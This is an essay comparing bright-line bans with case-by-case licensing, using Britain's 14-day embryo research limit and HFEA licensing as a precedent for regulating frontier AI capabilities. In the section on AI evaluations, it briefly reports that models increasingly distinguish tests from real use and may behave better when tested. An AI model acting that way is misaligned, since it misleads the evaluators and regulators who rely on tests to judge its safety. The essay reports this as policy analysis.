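# Bright-line prohibitions and case-by-case licensing for frontier AI capabilities

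## Two ways to control a risky technique

Bright-line prohibition and case-by-case licensing are two legal methods of controlling a technique that could do serious harm. A bright-line prohibition forbids something outright, and no official can permit it, however strong the case. Under case-by-case licensing, an authority permits a named applicant to carry out a specified activity. It bases the decision on evidence, attaches conditions, and can withdraw the licence. Governments have long used both methods, in areas from explosives to human embryos. They now face the same choice with the most capable AI models, some of which might help a novice build a biological weapon.

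Driving law uses both bright-line prohibitions and case-by-case licensing. It limits the alcohol in a driver's blood, and no office can exempt a driver who holds drink unusually well. But an agency decides person by person who may drive. It licenses learners who pass a test, sometimes on condition that they wear glasses, and can revoke a licence if the holder's sight fails.

A licensing system lets an official approve individual applications, while a bright-line prohibition gives no official that power. Both can be backed by criminal law, since driving without a licence is also a crime, and licensing can be as strict in practice as a prohibition. An authority that refused every applicant for ten years would still be running a licensing system, because the next applicant could bring better evidence and the authority would have to consider it. A bright line can also change, but only the body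 that made the rule, usually a legislature, can change it, and the change then applies to everybody.

Either method can produce a false pass, which permits something unsafe, or a false refusal, which blocks something safe. Lawmakers who set an alcohol limit knowingly accept some false refusals, since some drivers just above it would get home without trouble. These errors occur because the limit relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is meant to control. Here, alcohol stands in for dangerous driving. A driving examiner watches the person drive, which should reduce both kinds of error, provided that the test resembles real roads and the learner doesn't drive better for the examiner than at other times.

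### The British embryo regulator

Existing regimes often combine the two methods, banning some uses of a technique outright and requiring licences for others. British law on human embryos does this, and its regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has been making decisions for more than thirty years.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg and sperm meet in a laboratory dish, was born in 1978. Four years later, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*, the government set up a committee of inquiry to consider what the law should allow. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee, which reported in 1984. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose *Modernising fertility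 law* (2023) describes the Act as the first law of its kind in the world. The HFEA started work in 1991 and, according to the *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023), regulates both fertility treatment and research on human embryos.

The Act that gave the HFEA the job of licensing all creation and handling of embryos outside the body also, as Prospect's *Should the 14 day limit on embryo research be extended* notes, made breaking the 14-day limit a criminal offence. No laboratory may keep a human embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is the first visible sign of the body's axis, and once it appears the embryo can no longer split into twins. A biomedical lawyer, writing for the Progress Educational Trust in 2016, found the prohibition "about as fascinating as a brick wall",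 because a lawyer whose client asks whether research may run past day 14 need only answer no.

Within the limit, whether work is allowed depends on the application. The HFEA licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to use the gene-editing technique CRISPR-Cas9 on human embryos, which nobody had done outside China, according to HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments part 1* (2022). The rules did not determine the outcome in advance, so the institute had to make a case for the work and the HFEA had to judge it.

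In 2017, Warnock described a committee that wanted both a regulator and a ban. Its members agreed quickly that IVF should continue under legally binding regulation, and their first recommendation was a regulator. But "law needs certainty", as Warnock put it, and opponents of embryo research feared that each permission would lead to a larger one. Warnock thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope. So besides any protection it gave the embryo, the ban also helped politically, because it let people who distrusted scientists accept a system in which scientists could apply for permission. In *The Embryo and the Regulator*, a December 2024 speech, the HFEA's chief executive Peter Thompson called this Warnock's "essential bargain", under which researchers and clinicians could work so long as the regulation was tight.

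A banned technique can later become licensable. Regulations made in 2015 allowed the licensing of mitochondrial donation, which moves the nuclear DNA of a patient's egg or embryo into a donor's, so that the child does not inherit the patient's diseased mitochondria. In 2024 the HFEA's board backed a similar change for embryo research, which would extend the limit from 14 days to 28. Research beyond day 28 would remain banned, and Thompson explained that each applicant who wanted to go past day 14 would have to persuade a licence committee that the work needed it.

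### Frontier AI and its vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and producing images, whereas older systems did one thing each. The same model that helps a student with a virology course may also help someone who intends harm. This makes it hard to regulate frontier AI by purpose, which is largely how embryo law works.

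Developers train a model by having a computer repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers like it as a trigger for rules because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is a proxy, like blood alcohol. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts contributed to, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. A count of the operations in initial training does not reflect those improvements.

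A capability threshold is closer to the real concern. It is a stated level of ability, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon, at which a rule or safeguard takes effect. The threshold doesn't determine which rule or safeguard applies. Crossing it might bring a ban, a licensing requirement, or only extra security for the computers that hold the model. In AI policy, a proposed bright-line prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability is usually called a "red line". The term should be reserved for bans, but people also use it loosely for limits that a developer may cross after adding safeguards, which are not bright lines.

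Developers and governments run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as evaluation results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an evaluation found that a model gives good answers to questions about growing viruses, the safety case would have to include reasons why release is still acceptable, perhaps because filters stop the dangerous answers and testers tried hard to get round the filters and failed. An AI licensing authority would probably spend most of its time reading safety cases.

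The 2026 report describes how several companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Each company judged its own case, and they released the models with additional safeguards. A bright line set at that level of doubt would have prohibited release regardless of safeguards. Under a licensing system, an outside authority would have examined the safeguards and decided. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage such risks, and many of the commitments in this area have an "if-then" form: if a model reaches a given capability, the developer will take given precautions. These commitments resemble licence conditions, except that most are voluntary and the developer also acts as the licensing authority.

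Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. A bright line needs less evidence about each model, but its drafters have to know in advance where to put it. Licensing postpones that judgement but depends heavily on tests of each model. These tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and may behave better when tested.

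### Embryology as a precedent for AI

The idea that Britain's experience with embryos could guide its handling of AI is about a decade old. *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, a paper by Geoff Mulgan that grew out of a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in February 2016, proposed a new public body to oversee algorithms and machine learning. Mulgan, who then ran the innovation foundation Nesta, cited human fertilisation, biotech and energy as fields that had shown "how trust can be earned", and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had held back progress. He used these examples to argue for creating an institution, and did not rest his argument on fixed limits. His commission would "interrogate, inspect and influence" the technology but not license it. Nesta later reported that the government was putting the proposal into effect as the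 Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could advise but not forbid or license anything.

In *Regulating the Tyrell Corporation* (2021), Lawrence and Morley asked how the law would treat new beings with some moral status, whether they came from biotechnology or computer science. They cited UK statutes on companies, human tissue, embryos and genetically modified organisms, concluded that existing law would probably be inadequate, and argued for new regulatory structures.

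Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) makes the comparison most fully. Harding, a former political adviser in the British government and DeepMind's first global head of policy, argues from three precedents, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, IVF and the early internet, that democratic societies can govern a powerful technology without leaving it to the technologists. The argument from IVF is partly economic. Harding claims that the Warnock committee drew clear moral lines, and that the resulting political and legal clarity encouraged investment, helped a life sciences industry to grow and allowed some 400,000 IVF births in the UK. In a later interview, which BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* summarises, Harding said Britain's rules became a "gold standard" by taking the politics out of the technology.

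It seems safe to conclude from the work of British clinics and laboratories under the 1990 Act that strict rules need not stop a field from growing. It is harder to establish that the rules caused the growth. Louise Brown was born twelve years before the Act, so the Act can't explain Britain's early lead. The HFEA argues in its 2022 paper that oversight generated public trust and that trust made innovation easier, but a regulator is hardly a neutral judge of regulation. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, gives outside support, attributing the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the trust it has fostered. However, the limit barely restricted researchers for a quarter of a century because, as Warnock pointed out, nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days until 2016.

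It is also hard to use the British case to argue for clear limits in particular, because the history doesn't let us separate their effect from that of licensing. An investor in the 1990s could count on the 14-day limit staying in place, and equally on a regulator that would consider applications for work within it. The New World's *Critical Mass* describes the HFEA as widely admired for combining strong regulation with a permissive framework for research.

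Reviewers of Harding's book have doubted the analogy on other grounds. Mike Williams, in a *Book Review* for Exeter Cathedral, agreed that governments should set the bounds of AI but found the examples unconvincing, because one country made the embryo law, while AI is a global industry driven by companies with commercial reasons to resist regulation. He also worried that Britain took thirteen years to get from the first IVF birth to a working regulator, and few people expect AI to stay the same for that long. Ruth Aylett, in the Morning Star, gave Warnock more credit for reaching agreed rules amid the culture wars of the 1980s. She was sceptical of the Outer Space Treaty example because today's world lacks the two fairly stable great powers of the 1960s.

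Of Williams's two objections, the one about speed seems stronger to me. Even when the industry is global, a country can license what companies sell or run on its own territory, but there is no similar remedy for a slow legislature.

Not everyone in reproductive medicine regards the British system as a model either. Robert Winston, a pioneer of IVF, told the House of Lords in 2011 that the Act had been essential in its time but "has now passed its day", and that the research it covers is not really suited to regulation by the HFEA (Parallel Parliament, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority/Human Tissue Authority Debate*, 2011). An article in PoliticsHome praises the Act as "strict yet permissive" but warns that it may become a barrier to innovation, since Parliament has updated it only once. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which credits the Act's long life to Warnock's ethical groundwork,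 urged the government in June 2026 to revise it. The Council named embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that imitate an embryo without fertilisation, among the developments now outpacing the law. Harding may well be right about the decades after 1990 and these critics right about the present, since clear wording gives confidence only while it fits the science, which keeps changing.

Britain has not applied the lesson to AI. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In August 2026 the commentator oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still calling on the government to deliver it. Any such law would have to settle which capabilities, if any, no licence could permit. The 1990 Act settled that question for embryos with a single number, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

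## How the 14-day limit on embryo research works

The number 14 is one part of a longer rule. Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* starts by forbidding anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body "except in pursuance of a licence". A later subsection opens with the words "A licence cannot authorise" and lists what the HFEA has no power to permit. Parliament originally put four things on the list:

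- keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears
- placing an embryo in an animal
- replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from any person or other embryo
- keeping or using an embryo in circumstances that regulations prohibit

The last item lets ministers add prohibitions by regulation, without a new Act. Section 3 gives them no similar power to lengthen the time limit, so regulations can tighten the rule but not relax it.

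The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* now contains only three of the four prohibitions. A 2008 Act repealed the ban on replacing nuclei with effect from October 2009, eighteen years after the ban came into force. Parliament retained the ban on keeping embryos past the primitive streak, which was in the same list and under the same absolute wording, so that wording can't by itself explain why the 14-day limit has lasted.

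### How the Act counts to 14

Under the Act, the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of 14 days at the latest, so if an embryo develops slowly and has no streak by then, the law treats it as having one. Parliament used plainer wording when it later wrote a parallel limit for embryos that combine human and animal material, which falls at "the earliest of" the streak's appearance and the end of 14 days.

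Under the original wording, the count began on the day a laboratory mixed the eggs and sperm. The 2008 Act changed this to the day when "the process of creating the embryo began", which also covers embryos made without fertilisation, such as clones. That day counts as day one, so a laboratory that mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March must stop by the end of 14 March. Embryologists who call 1 March "day 0" would call 14 March day 13. Time in the freezer doesn't count. If the laboratory freezes the embryo on 6 March and thaws it three years later, it still has about eight days left.

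The 14-day limit is a slightly cautious proxy for the appearance of the primitive streak. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, put the streak at around day 15, so the limit usually comes first. The rule therefore produces a small set of false refusals, because researchers have to give up some embryos a day or two before the stage that the rule is about.

In return, breaches become easy to prove, because a prosecutor needs only two dates from the laboratory's records. If the law mentioned only the streak, the prosecutor would need an expert to say what stage the embryo had reached, and Warnock expected the accused to reply that the embryo was developing unusually slowly. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, "and everyone can keep and examine records." The HFEA's inspectors must make sure that those records are unambiguous. The method still depends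 on honest records, since counting the days would be unlikely to reveal a false starting date.

*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) quotes the sociologist Sarah Franklin's remark that the appearance of the primitive streak is "legally irrelevant" because the 14-day period has replaced it. This is slightly overstated, since an embryo whose streak appeared on day 12 would already be over the limit, but it fairly describes how anyone would enforce the rule.

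The limit has no exceptions, and Warnock explained why it does not need them. The law on late abortion needs exceptions because real human necessity may arise after the time limit has passed. Nobody faces a comparable emergency over an embryo in a dish. A researcher who has to stop at day 14 loses knowledge that may be important, but no patient's treatment depends on that particular embryo.

### How the committee arrived at the number

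In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), Franklin reconstructed the choice of the 14-day limit from government files that came to light in 2016. On 9 November 1983, fifteen of the Warnock committee's sixteen members spent a whole day on embryo research. The first major item was a count of letters received: 284 objected to experiments on embryos, another 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and eight supported IVF.

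A briefing paper offered three possible limits: five to six days, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb; 11 to 12 days, when it finishes implanting; and 14 days. The Home Office's chief inspector suggested 20 days, and Hammond-Browning found that two Scottish medical bodies proposed 21. But the 14-day limit already had support. An American ethics board had proposed it in 1979, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* recounts, and Britain's Medical Research Council and British Medical Association had recently put it in their own guidelines. When the committee settled on 14 days in December 1983, some members argued that scientists already widely regarded it as reasonable.

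The committee justified the limit with biology. Anne McLaren, its developmental biologist, taught the other members how an embryo develops, and two facts mattered most. The nervous system starts to form only at about 22 days, so a 14-day embryo can't feel pain, and an embryo that can still split into twins isn't yet one definite individual. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled in 2008 that the argument about individuality persuaded most members that 14 days was "as good a cut-off point as any".

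The committee had considered a simpler justification, that laboratories couldn't keep embryos alive any longer, but distrusted it. The briefing paper warned that "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn any cut-off chosen on practical grounds. Croft said that if "some clever person" later kept an embryo going for 21 days, the committee would have nothing to say.

Warnock thought a biological marker alone would fail because another scientist could always propose a different one as more important. So the committee set the limit as a number of days and used biology to justify it. In 2017 she wrote that the charge that the limit is arbitrary was "partly justified", because the number could have been slightly different, but that the committee had not drawn it "out of a hat". She also accepted that scientists might learn a surprising amount from two or three extra days.

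Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research, and members especially disagreed about creating embryos for research. Three of the dissenters thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it.

### Objections from both sides

Opinion outside the committee was about evenly split. Hammond-Browning examined 97 submissions from organisations that bore on embryo research and counted 36 against it and 33 in favour, with no clear view in the rest. The opponents' main argument has changed little since. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A Briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) Consultation* (2023) argues that each of us was once an embryo, so destroying an embryo kills a human being in the first stage of life. On this view, a 14-day limit is no better than a 28-day one, because the research is wrong at any stage. The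 Centre, a Catholic institute, also complains that British law refers to respecting the embryo's "special status" while helping scientists to use embryos up.

The usual reply is gradualism, the view that an embryo matters from the start but matters more as it develops. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis told the committee that an embryo's value might rise from zero to "infinity" between conception and birth, and that this could justify very early research to prevent suffering. Hammond-Browning found no other submission that stated the position so clearly, but the committee's majority more or less adopted it. Two decades later, a House of Commons committee still considered gradualism the most "ethically sound and pragmatic solution", according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

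Gradualism won't persuade anyone who believes that an embryo has full human status from fertilisation, because it explains how the law can protect something without protecting it absolutely, and they have already ruled that out. Warnock's committee declined to say when life begins to matter and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. Many philosophers found this evasive. Hammond-Browning replies that a committee told to decide the embryo's moral status would never have agreed on a report, which seems right given the evidence Warnock's committee had.

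Other critics accept embryo research but see nothing special about day 14. The philosopher John Harris pointed out that the potential for a human being exists as much before the primitive streak as after it. The streak only shows how many potential human beings there are. Opponents of research make the same criticism and conclude that the limit should be zero, but BioNews' *Podcast review the ethics of growing human embryos in the lab* reports that Harris wants it extended. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* calls twinning "an odd rationale" because no embryo in a research laboratory will become an individual anyway.

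The 14-day limit is also hard to reconcile with abortion law. Cook's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* summarises the bioethicist Sophia McCully's case for a longer limit. McCully notes that a woman may legally abort a much older embryo and consent to research on its tissue, while researchers may not study a 15-day embryo that nobody meant to implant.

Even people who defend the limit have doubts about the biology. Blackshaw and Rodger observe that most embryos never split, so an individual is almost always present well before day 14. Research on twinning could also move the line in either direction. Conjoined twins may, very rarely, form as late as day 21, which would support a later limit. But Gonzalo Herranz hypothesized in 2013 that identical twins separate at the embryo's first cell division. If he is right, the twinning argument would justify almost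 no embryo research.

The best answer to these critics does not depend on day 14 being special. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* stresses that Warnock's committee never thought an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on that day. The American law professor Hank Greely, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, accepts that development is seamless but says lines need to be drawn "especially when" nature doesn't provide them.

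This is a good argument for having a limit, but a weaker one for setting it at 14 days, since it would support 13 or 16 just as well. It is stronger as an argument against extending the limit, because any new number would be open to the same objection. Blackshaw and Rodger add that some arguments for extending it would also justify much later experiments. If research is acceptable because the embryo can no longer be implanted and so has no future, it would also be acceptable to experiment on a fetus in an artificial environment almost up to the point where it could survive.

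### A limit nobody could reach

The 14-day limit's age and clean record are weak evidence of its quality, because until 2016 no laboratory could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. Researchers mostly kept embryos alive for three to five days, and *The beginning of becoming a human* (2024) remarks that two weeks was more than enough for anything embryologists wanted to do in 1984. Supporters of the British system still often cite its age as evidence of its quality. Baroness Hooper told the House of Lords in 2007 that the law's survival was "proof of the value" of the preparation behind it.

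Researchers had been unable to keep embryos developing in the laboratory much beyond implantation, the stage about seven days after fertilisation when an embryo normally attaches to the womb. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group in Cambridge worked out, first with mice, how to remove an embryo's outer coat, let the embryo attach to a dish and keep it developing. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (2017) describes how the group then applied the method to human embryos. While that work was still at an early stage, the group taught the procedure to Alessia Deglincerti, of Ali Brivanlou's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York, so that an independent team could try to replicate the results.

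Both groups published in 2016. *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* (2022) says that they grew embryos for 13 days and stopped for ethical reasons, not because the technique had failed. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018) gives the end point as 13 or 14 days and reports that both groups cited the rule. Under the Act's way of counting, the thirteenth day after fertilisation is the last permitted day, so the experiments seem to have run right up to the limit. By 2019, other laboratories had kept monkey embryos alive for 20 days, so human embryos could probably also survive past 14.

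The New York team stopped even though British criminal law didn't apply to it. By then scientists in many countries followed the limit as an ethical guideline. Two teams had a working technique and an obvious reason to continue, and the fact that both stopped is probably the best single piece of evidence that the limit has real authority.

But two teams stopping is limited evidence. The limit has seriously constrained research for only about ten of its thirty-five years. Calls to lengthen it began almost as soon as researchers could reach it, and the HFEA now supports extending it to 28 days. Warnock admitted that opponents of research could now argue that the rule had survived "simply because no researcher had the technique" to break it.

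The earlier decades are still some evidence that the limit can last, because it was under political pressure from people who wanted less embryo research. Warnock remembered fierce opposition when Parliament passed the Act and each time Parliament amended it, but research up to 14 days survived all of these debates. Until 2016, though, the limit had faced little pressure from people who wanted more research.

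### What the limit bought

Warnock says in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule* (2018) that a definite limit in days was "the only reason" the law "managed to get through Parliament". In February 1985, the year after her committee proposed the limit, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped experiments on IVF embryos altogether. The bill never became law, but the vote suggests a more complicated history, since MPs already knew of the 14-day proposal and it plainly hadn't reassured them.

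Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the change by 1990 to scientists presenting a united front while the religious opposition broke up. Supporters of research also came to talk much more about preventing genetic disease, which had been a minor theme in the early debates. Without a fixed limit, Parliament might still have refused to allow the research. Warnock was well placed to judge this because she had spent those six years lobbying for the law, but that also meant she wasn't a detached witness.

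The case that the limit built public trust after 1990 rests mostly on comparisons between countries. Franklin argues that Britain has had enough public confidence to revise its law repeatedly, whereas Germany has rigid rules with shrinking support and the United States has a patchwork of state laws. She cites a 2018 study by Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who found that controversial work on embryos had gone "markedly more smoothly" in Britain than in other Western countries. The HFEA approved a series of new techniques without the uproar or deadlock that comparable debates caused in Germany and the United States.

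The difference looks real, but the three countries differ in far more than a time limit. Jasanoff and Metzler themselves suggest that Britain's extensive public consultations may explain it. Germany also fits poorly with the idea that clarity earns trust, because its law rests on an absolute ethical principle, which is at least as clear as a number of days. Franklin thinks British law has proved more resilient partly because it does not rest on such a principle. If she is right, the 14-day limit owes its resilience more to being a tolerable compromise than to being a bright line.

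The lack of uproar may also make trust look wider than it was. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre quotes a 2002 exchange in which an American ethicist asked Suzi Leather, then chair of the HFEA, whether the authority had any members who opposed embryo research. "No, we don't," she replied, explaining that such members would stop the authority from making decisions. The HFEA could reasonably want members willing to apply the law, but this arrangement can't have done much to win over people who rejected the law.

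The evidence on investment is even weaker. Franklin says that people in fields such as regenerative medicine consider a stable and predictable legal environment vital, and the support she cites includes a 2013 speech by a government minister. This shows what policymakers believed about investors, but not that any investor chose Britain because of the 14-day limit. Nobody in this debate has compared measurements of public trust from before and after 1990, so Blackshaw and Rodger's prediction that a longer limit could damage trust also lacks data to support it.

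## How an embryo research licence is granted or refused

Up to day 14, the HFEA decides what researchers may do with human embryos, and each licence covers a single project. A laboratory with permission to study how embryos absorb nutrients must apply again before it uses embryos to try out a new genetic test.

### What the law requires

Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the HFEA can license a research project only if the research appears to it to be "necessary or desirable" for a listed purpose, and it is satisfied that using human embryos is necessary, not just desirable. It must therefore refuse a licence for even a valuable project if mouse embryos or stem cells would do just as well.

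Parliament's original list had five purposes, all connected with reproduction:

- better treatment of infertility
- knowledge of what causes congenital disease, meaning disease present from birth
- knowledge of what causes miscarriage
- more effective contraception
- ways to find abnormal genes or chromosomes in an embryo before it implants

Ministers could add purposes by regulation, provided that the research would increase knowledge about embryos or disease, or help people apply that knowledge. Both Houses of Parliament approved *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, which came into force on 31 January 2001 and added three purposes: increasing knowledge about how embryos develop, increasing knowledge about serious disease, and using such knowledge to develop treatments for serious disease. These allowed researchers to use embryos to work towards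 stem cell therapies. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* merged the original and added purposes into one list, which now has eight, and extended them to serious conditions that aren't diseases, such as nerve injury.

The power to add purposes let ministers relax the licensing rules without a new Act, which they can't do with the 14-day limit. The 2001 additions made the purpose requirement much easier to meet, since nearly any competent experiment on an embryo adds to knowledge about how embryos develop. The HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK*, which covers 2010, shows that 18 of the 24 projects then running had a licence for that purpose. Since 2001, an applicant's main task has probably been to show that the project can't be done without human embryos.

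### From first enquiry to decision

An applicant starts with an enquiry form, and HFEA staff usually follow up with a conversation. According to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, staff explain how to meet the licence committee's requirements before the applicant applies. The applicant then needs approval from an independent research ethics committee and must name a "person responsible", who answers for the laboratory's compliance with the law.

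The HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024) list the documents for a new application, including a floor plan, the leaflets and consent forms for people donating embryos, and evidence of ethics approval. The HFEA's *Licence fees* (2024) lists a fee of £500 for most projects and £750 for those that derive stem cells from embryos or use cell nuclear replacement, the technique behind cloning.

The HFEA sends each application to outside scientists. They advise on whether the research serves a permitted purpose, whether it matters to the field, whether somebody has already done it, and whether it justifies using human embryos. Inspectors visit the laboratory. The application, the reviews and the inspection report then go to the Licence Committee, a group of HFEA board members that meets every other month. In 2010 the HFEA required a lay member to chair the committee that handled research, to limit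 the influence of scientists' interests. The HFEA now aims to process most applications within four months.

A licence lasts for up to three years and lists the permitted activities, such as storing embryos or creating them. Under the HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022), a laboratory must get the licence changed before doing anything not listed. Renewal involves the same scrutiny as a new application, so every few years the researchers must justify the project again, using their results so far.

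### Gene editing at the Francis Crick Institute

Project R0162, which the HFEA first licensed in 2005, made stem cells from embryos that IVF patients had donated. Its licence was due to expire in March 2016. Kathy Niakan, the person responsible for the project, applied to renew it and to add experiments with CRISPR-Cas9, a technique that guides an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell often disables the gene when it repairs the cut.

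Niakan wanted to disable individual genes in human embryos to find out what each one does, starting with OCT4. Mouse embryos without this gene can't form the cluster of cells that would become the body, but Niakan's group had found that the gene is active at different times in humans. Later experiments would look at genes active in human but not mouse embryos. The group planned to practise on stem cells before working on embryos.

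The HFEA's *Licence Committee* minutes (2016) and the inspection report published with them describe a visit by two inspectors to the laboratory on 20 October 2015. The inspectors checked that the laboratory labelled every embryo individually and kept records that would stop anyone growing one past day 14. They noticed that an incubator in a shared room had no lock, and Niakan agreed not to use it until it had one.

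The inspectors found one major fault, that no ethics committee had approved the gene editing. The ethics committee had told the laboratory to wait until the HFEA granted a licence, but the HFEA's rules required ethics approval with the application. After several discussions the ethics committee agreed to consider the request, but it had not decided by the time the Licence Committee met.

Both outside reviewers had serious doubts. One questioned whether the team could get enough normal one-cell embryos, which the editing would need, and so could not support the research. The other asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible and whether the team had enough experience with the technique. This reviewer also worried about how few embryos survived freezing and thawing. That worry had some basis, since over three years the laboratory had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which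 only 118 were good enough to use.

Niakan replied to both at length. The reviewer who had withheld support then amended one section of the review, though the minutes don't record a change of verdict.

The Licence Committee met on 14 January 2016, although a later HFEA paper dates the decision to 2015. It had four members, including a bishop, Lee Rayfield, who was deputy chair. The committee accepted that the project needed human embryos, because some of the genes have no active counterpart in mouse embryos at the same stage and stem cells can't imitate everything an embryo does. It found that the research served three of the permitted purposes: increasing knowledge of how embryos develop, developing treatments for serious disease, and advancing infertility treatment. For the two medical purposes, it relied on benefits that might come "in the long term".

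One reviewer had suggested RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without cutting DNA. The committee preferred CRISPR-Cas9 because it considered it more efficient and precise. It also took the suggestion as support for studying gene function in embryos, which was generous given that the review was critical.

The committee accepted that the supply of embryos might affect whether the research was feasible, but said this should not affect the decision to renew. That reasoning is questionable, because if the team ran out of suitable embryos halfway through, it would have destroyed the earlier ones for very little, and their use would be hard to call necessary. Niakan's plan dealt with this problem better. It included an estimate of how many embryos each stage would need, and the team would move to the next stage only if the results justified it.

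The remaining problem was the missing ethics approval. The committee's legal adviser said it could postpone the decision or attach a condition. The committee renewed the licence for three years on the condition that none of the new work start until an ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had acknowledged the evidence of approval. The older stem cell work could continue in the meantime. The committee also asked to see the project's annual data and to decide any future renewal itself.

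### Permitting research while forbidding use

When the HFEA announced the decision, it pointed out that placing any of these embryos in a woman would be illegal. Opponents of gene editing chiefly feared the birth of a child who had altered DNA and might pass it on. The law let scientists edit embryos but set a bright-line prohibition on the step that could lead to such a birth.

This arrangement made a wrongly granted licence much less harmful. If the committee had misjudged Niakan's project, the laboratory would have wasted donated embryos, a grave loss to anyone who thinks an embryo has full human status, but no child would have been harmed. The committee could therefore approve a promising plan without proof that editing was safe. The research could also provide some of that proof, or show that editing was dangerous, because the team planned to check edited embryos for cuts in the wrong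 places. A ban on all embryo editing would have prevented anyone in Britain from gathering this evidence.

The separation between research and use works partly because one doesn't turn into the other by accident. Somebody has to place the embryo in a patient, and a court would have little trouble recognising that act.

The ban on use need not be permanent, however. In 2005 the HFEA licensed scientists at Newcastle University to try a form of mitochondrial donation on fertilised eggs. CORDIS's *HFEA awards licence for pioneering mitochondrial research* said that the resulting egg "would never be allowed to develop into a baby". That was true of the project's eggs, but in 2015 Parliament allowed clinics to apply to use the technique in treatment.

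Opponents had warned of something like this at the time. Josephine Quintavalle, of the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, accused the HFEA of "turning this country into the wild west". The research licence can fairly be called a first step towards treatment, but the HFEA could not take the next step itself. When Parliament took that step, it could consider research that a complete ban would have prevented.

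### How often the HFEA refuses

The HFEA rarely refuses a research application. A written answer on Parallel Parliament lists 158 licences granted and four refused from 2004 to 2014, a refusal rate of about 2.5%. Three of the refusals came in 2004 and one in 2010. In a 2023 answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the government said that the Licence Committee had rejected no research application since March 2011. The 2023 answer starts in 2011 because of how the HFEA's records are kept, not because policy changed. UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016) reproduces a minister's explanation that the records were easy to search only from that year. The 2004–2014 figures show no refusals in early 2011 either, so the HFEA seems to have gone at least twelve years without one. It was still considering research applications in September 2025, according to its *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025).

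The 158 licences almost certainly include renewals, since only 24 projects were running in 2010. The same project could be counted several times, and projects that have passed once are likely to pass again. The refusal rate for new projects would be a better measure, but neither answer includes it.

A refusal may also reveal little about the quality of the science. The HFEA at first rejected the Newcastle project, probably as one of the three refusals in 2004. According to a commentary in BioNews, the objection was legal, not scientific. The 1990 Act barred research licences from authorising "altering the genetic structure of any cell" in an embryo, unless regulations made an exception. BioNews reported that an appeal committee allowed the research after hearing that "genetic structure" had no precise scientific meaning. The applicants' lawyer complained that the process had taken a year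 and a half and three hearings.

The clause was written as a prohibition, like the 14-day limit, but it gave the HFEA much less certainty because people could disagree about what it covered. Parliament dropped it for research in the 2008 reform. If it had remained, it would presumably have blocked Niakan's gene editing, which altered genetic structure under any interpretation.

The refusal count doesn't include delays. On 7 November 2006, teams at King's College London and Newcastle applied to put human genetic material into animal eggs after removing most of the animal's own. According to the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*, the HFEA concluded in January 2007 that such embryos probably fell within its powers, then postponed the applications to hold a public consultation. It feared a legal challenge if it decided unfairly.

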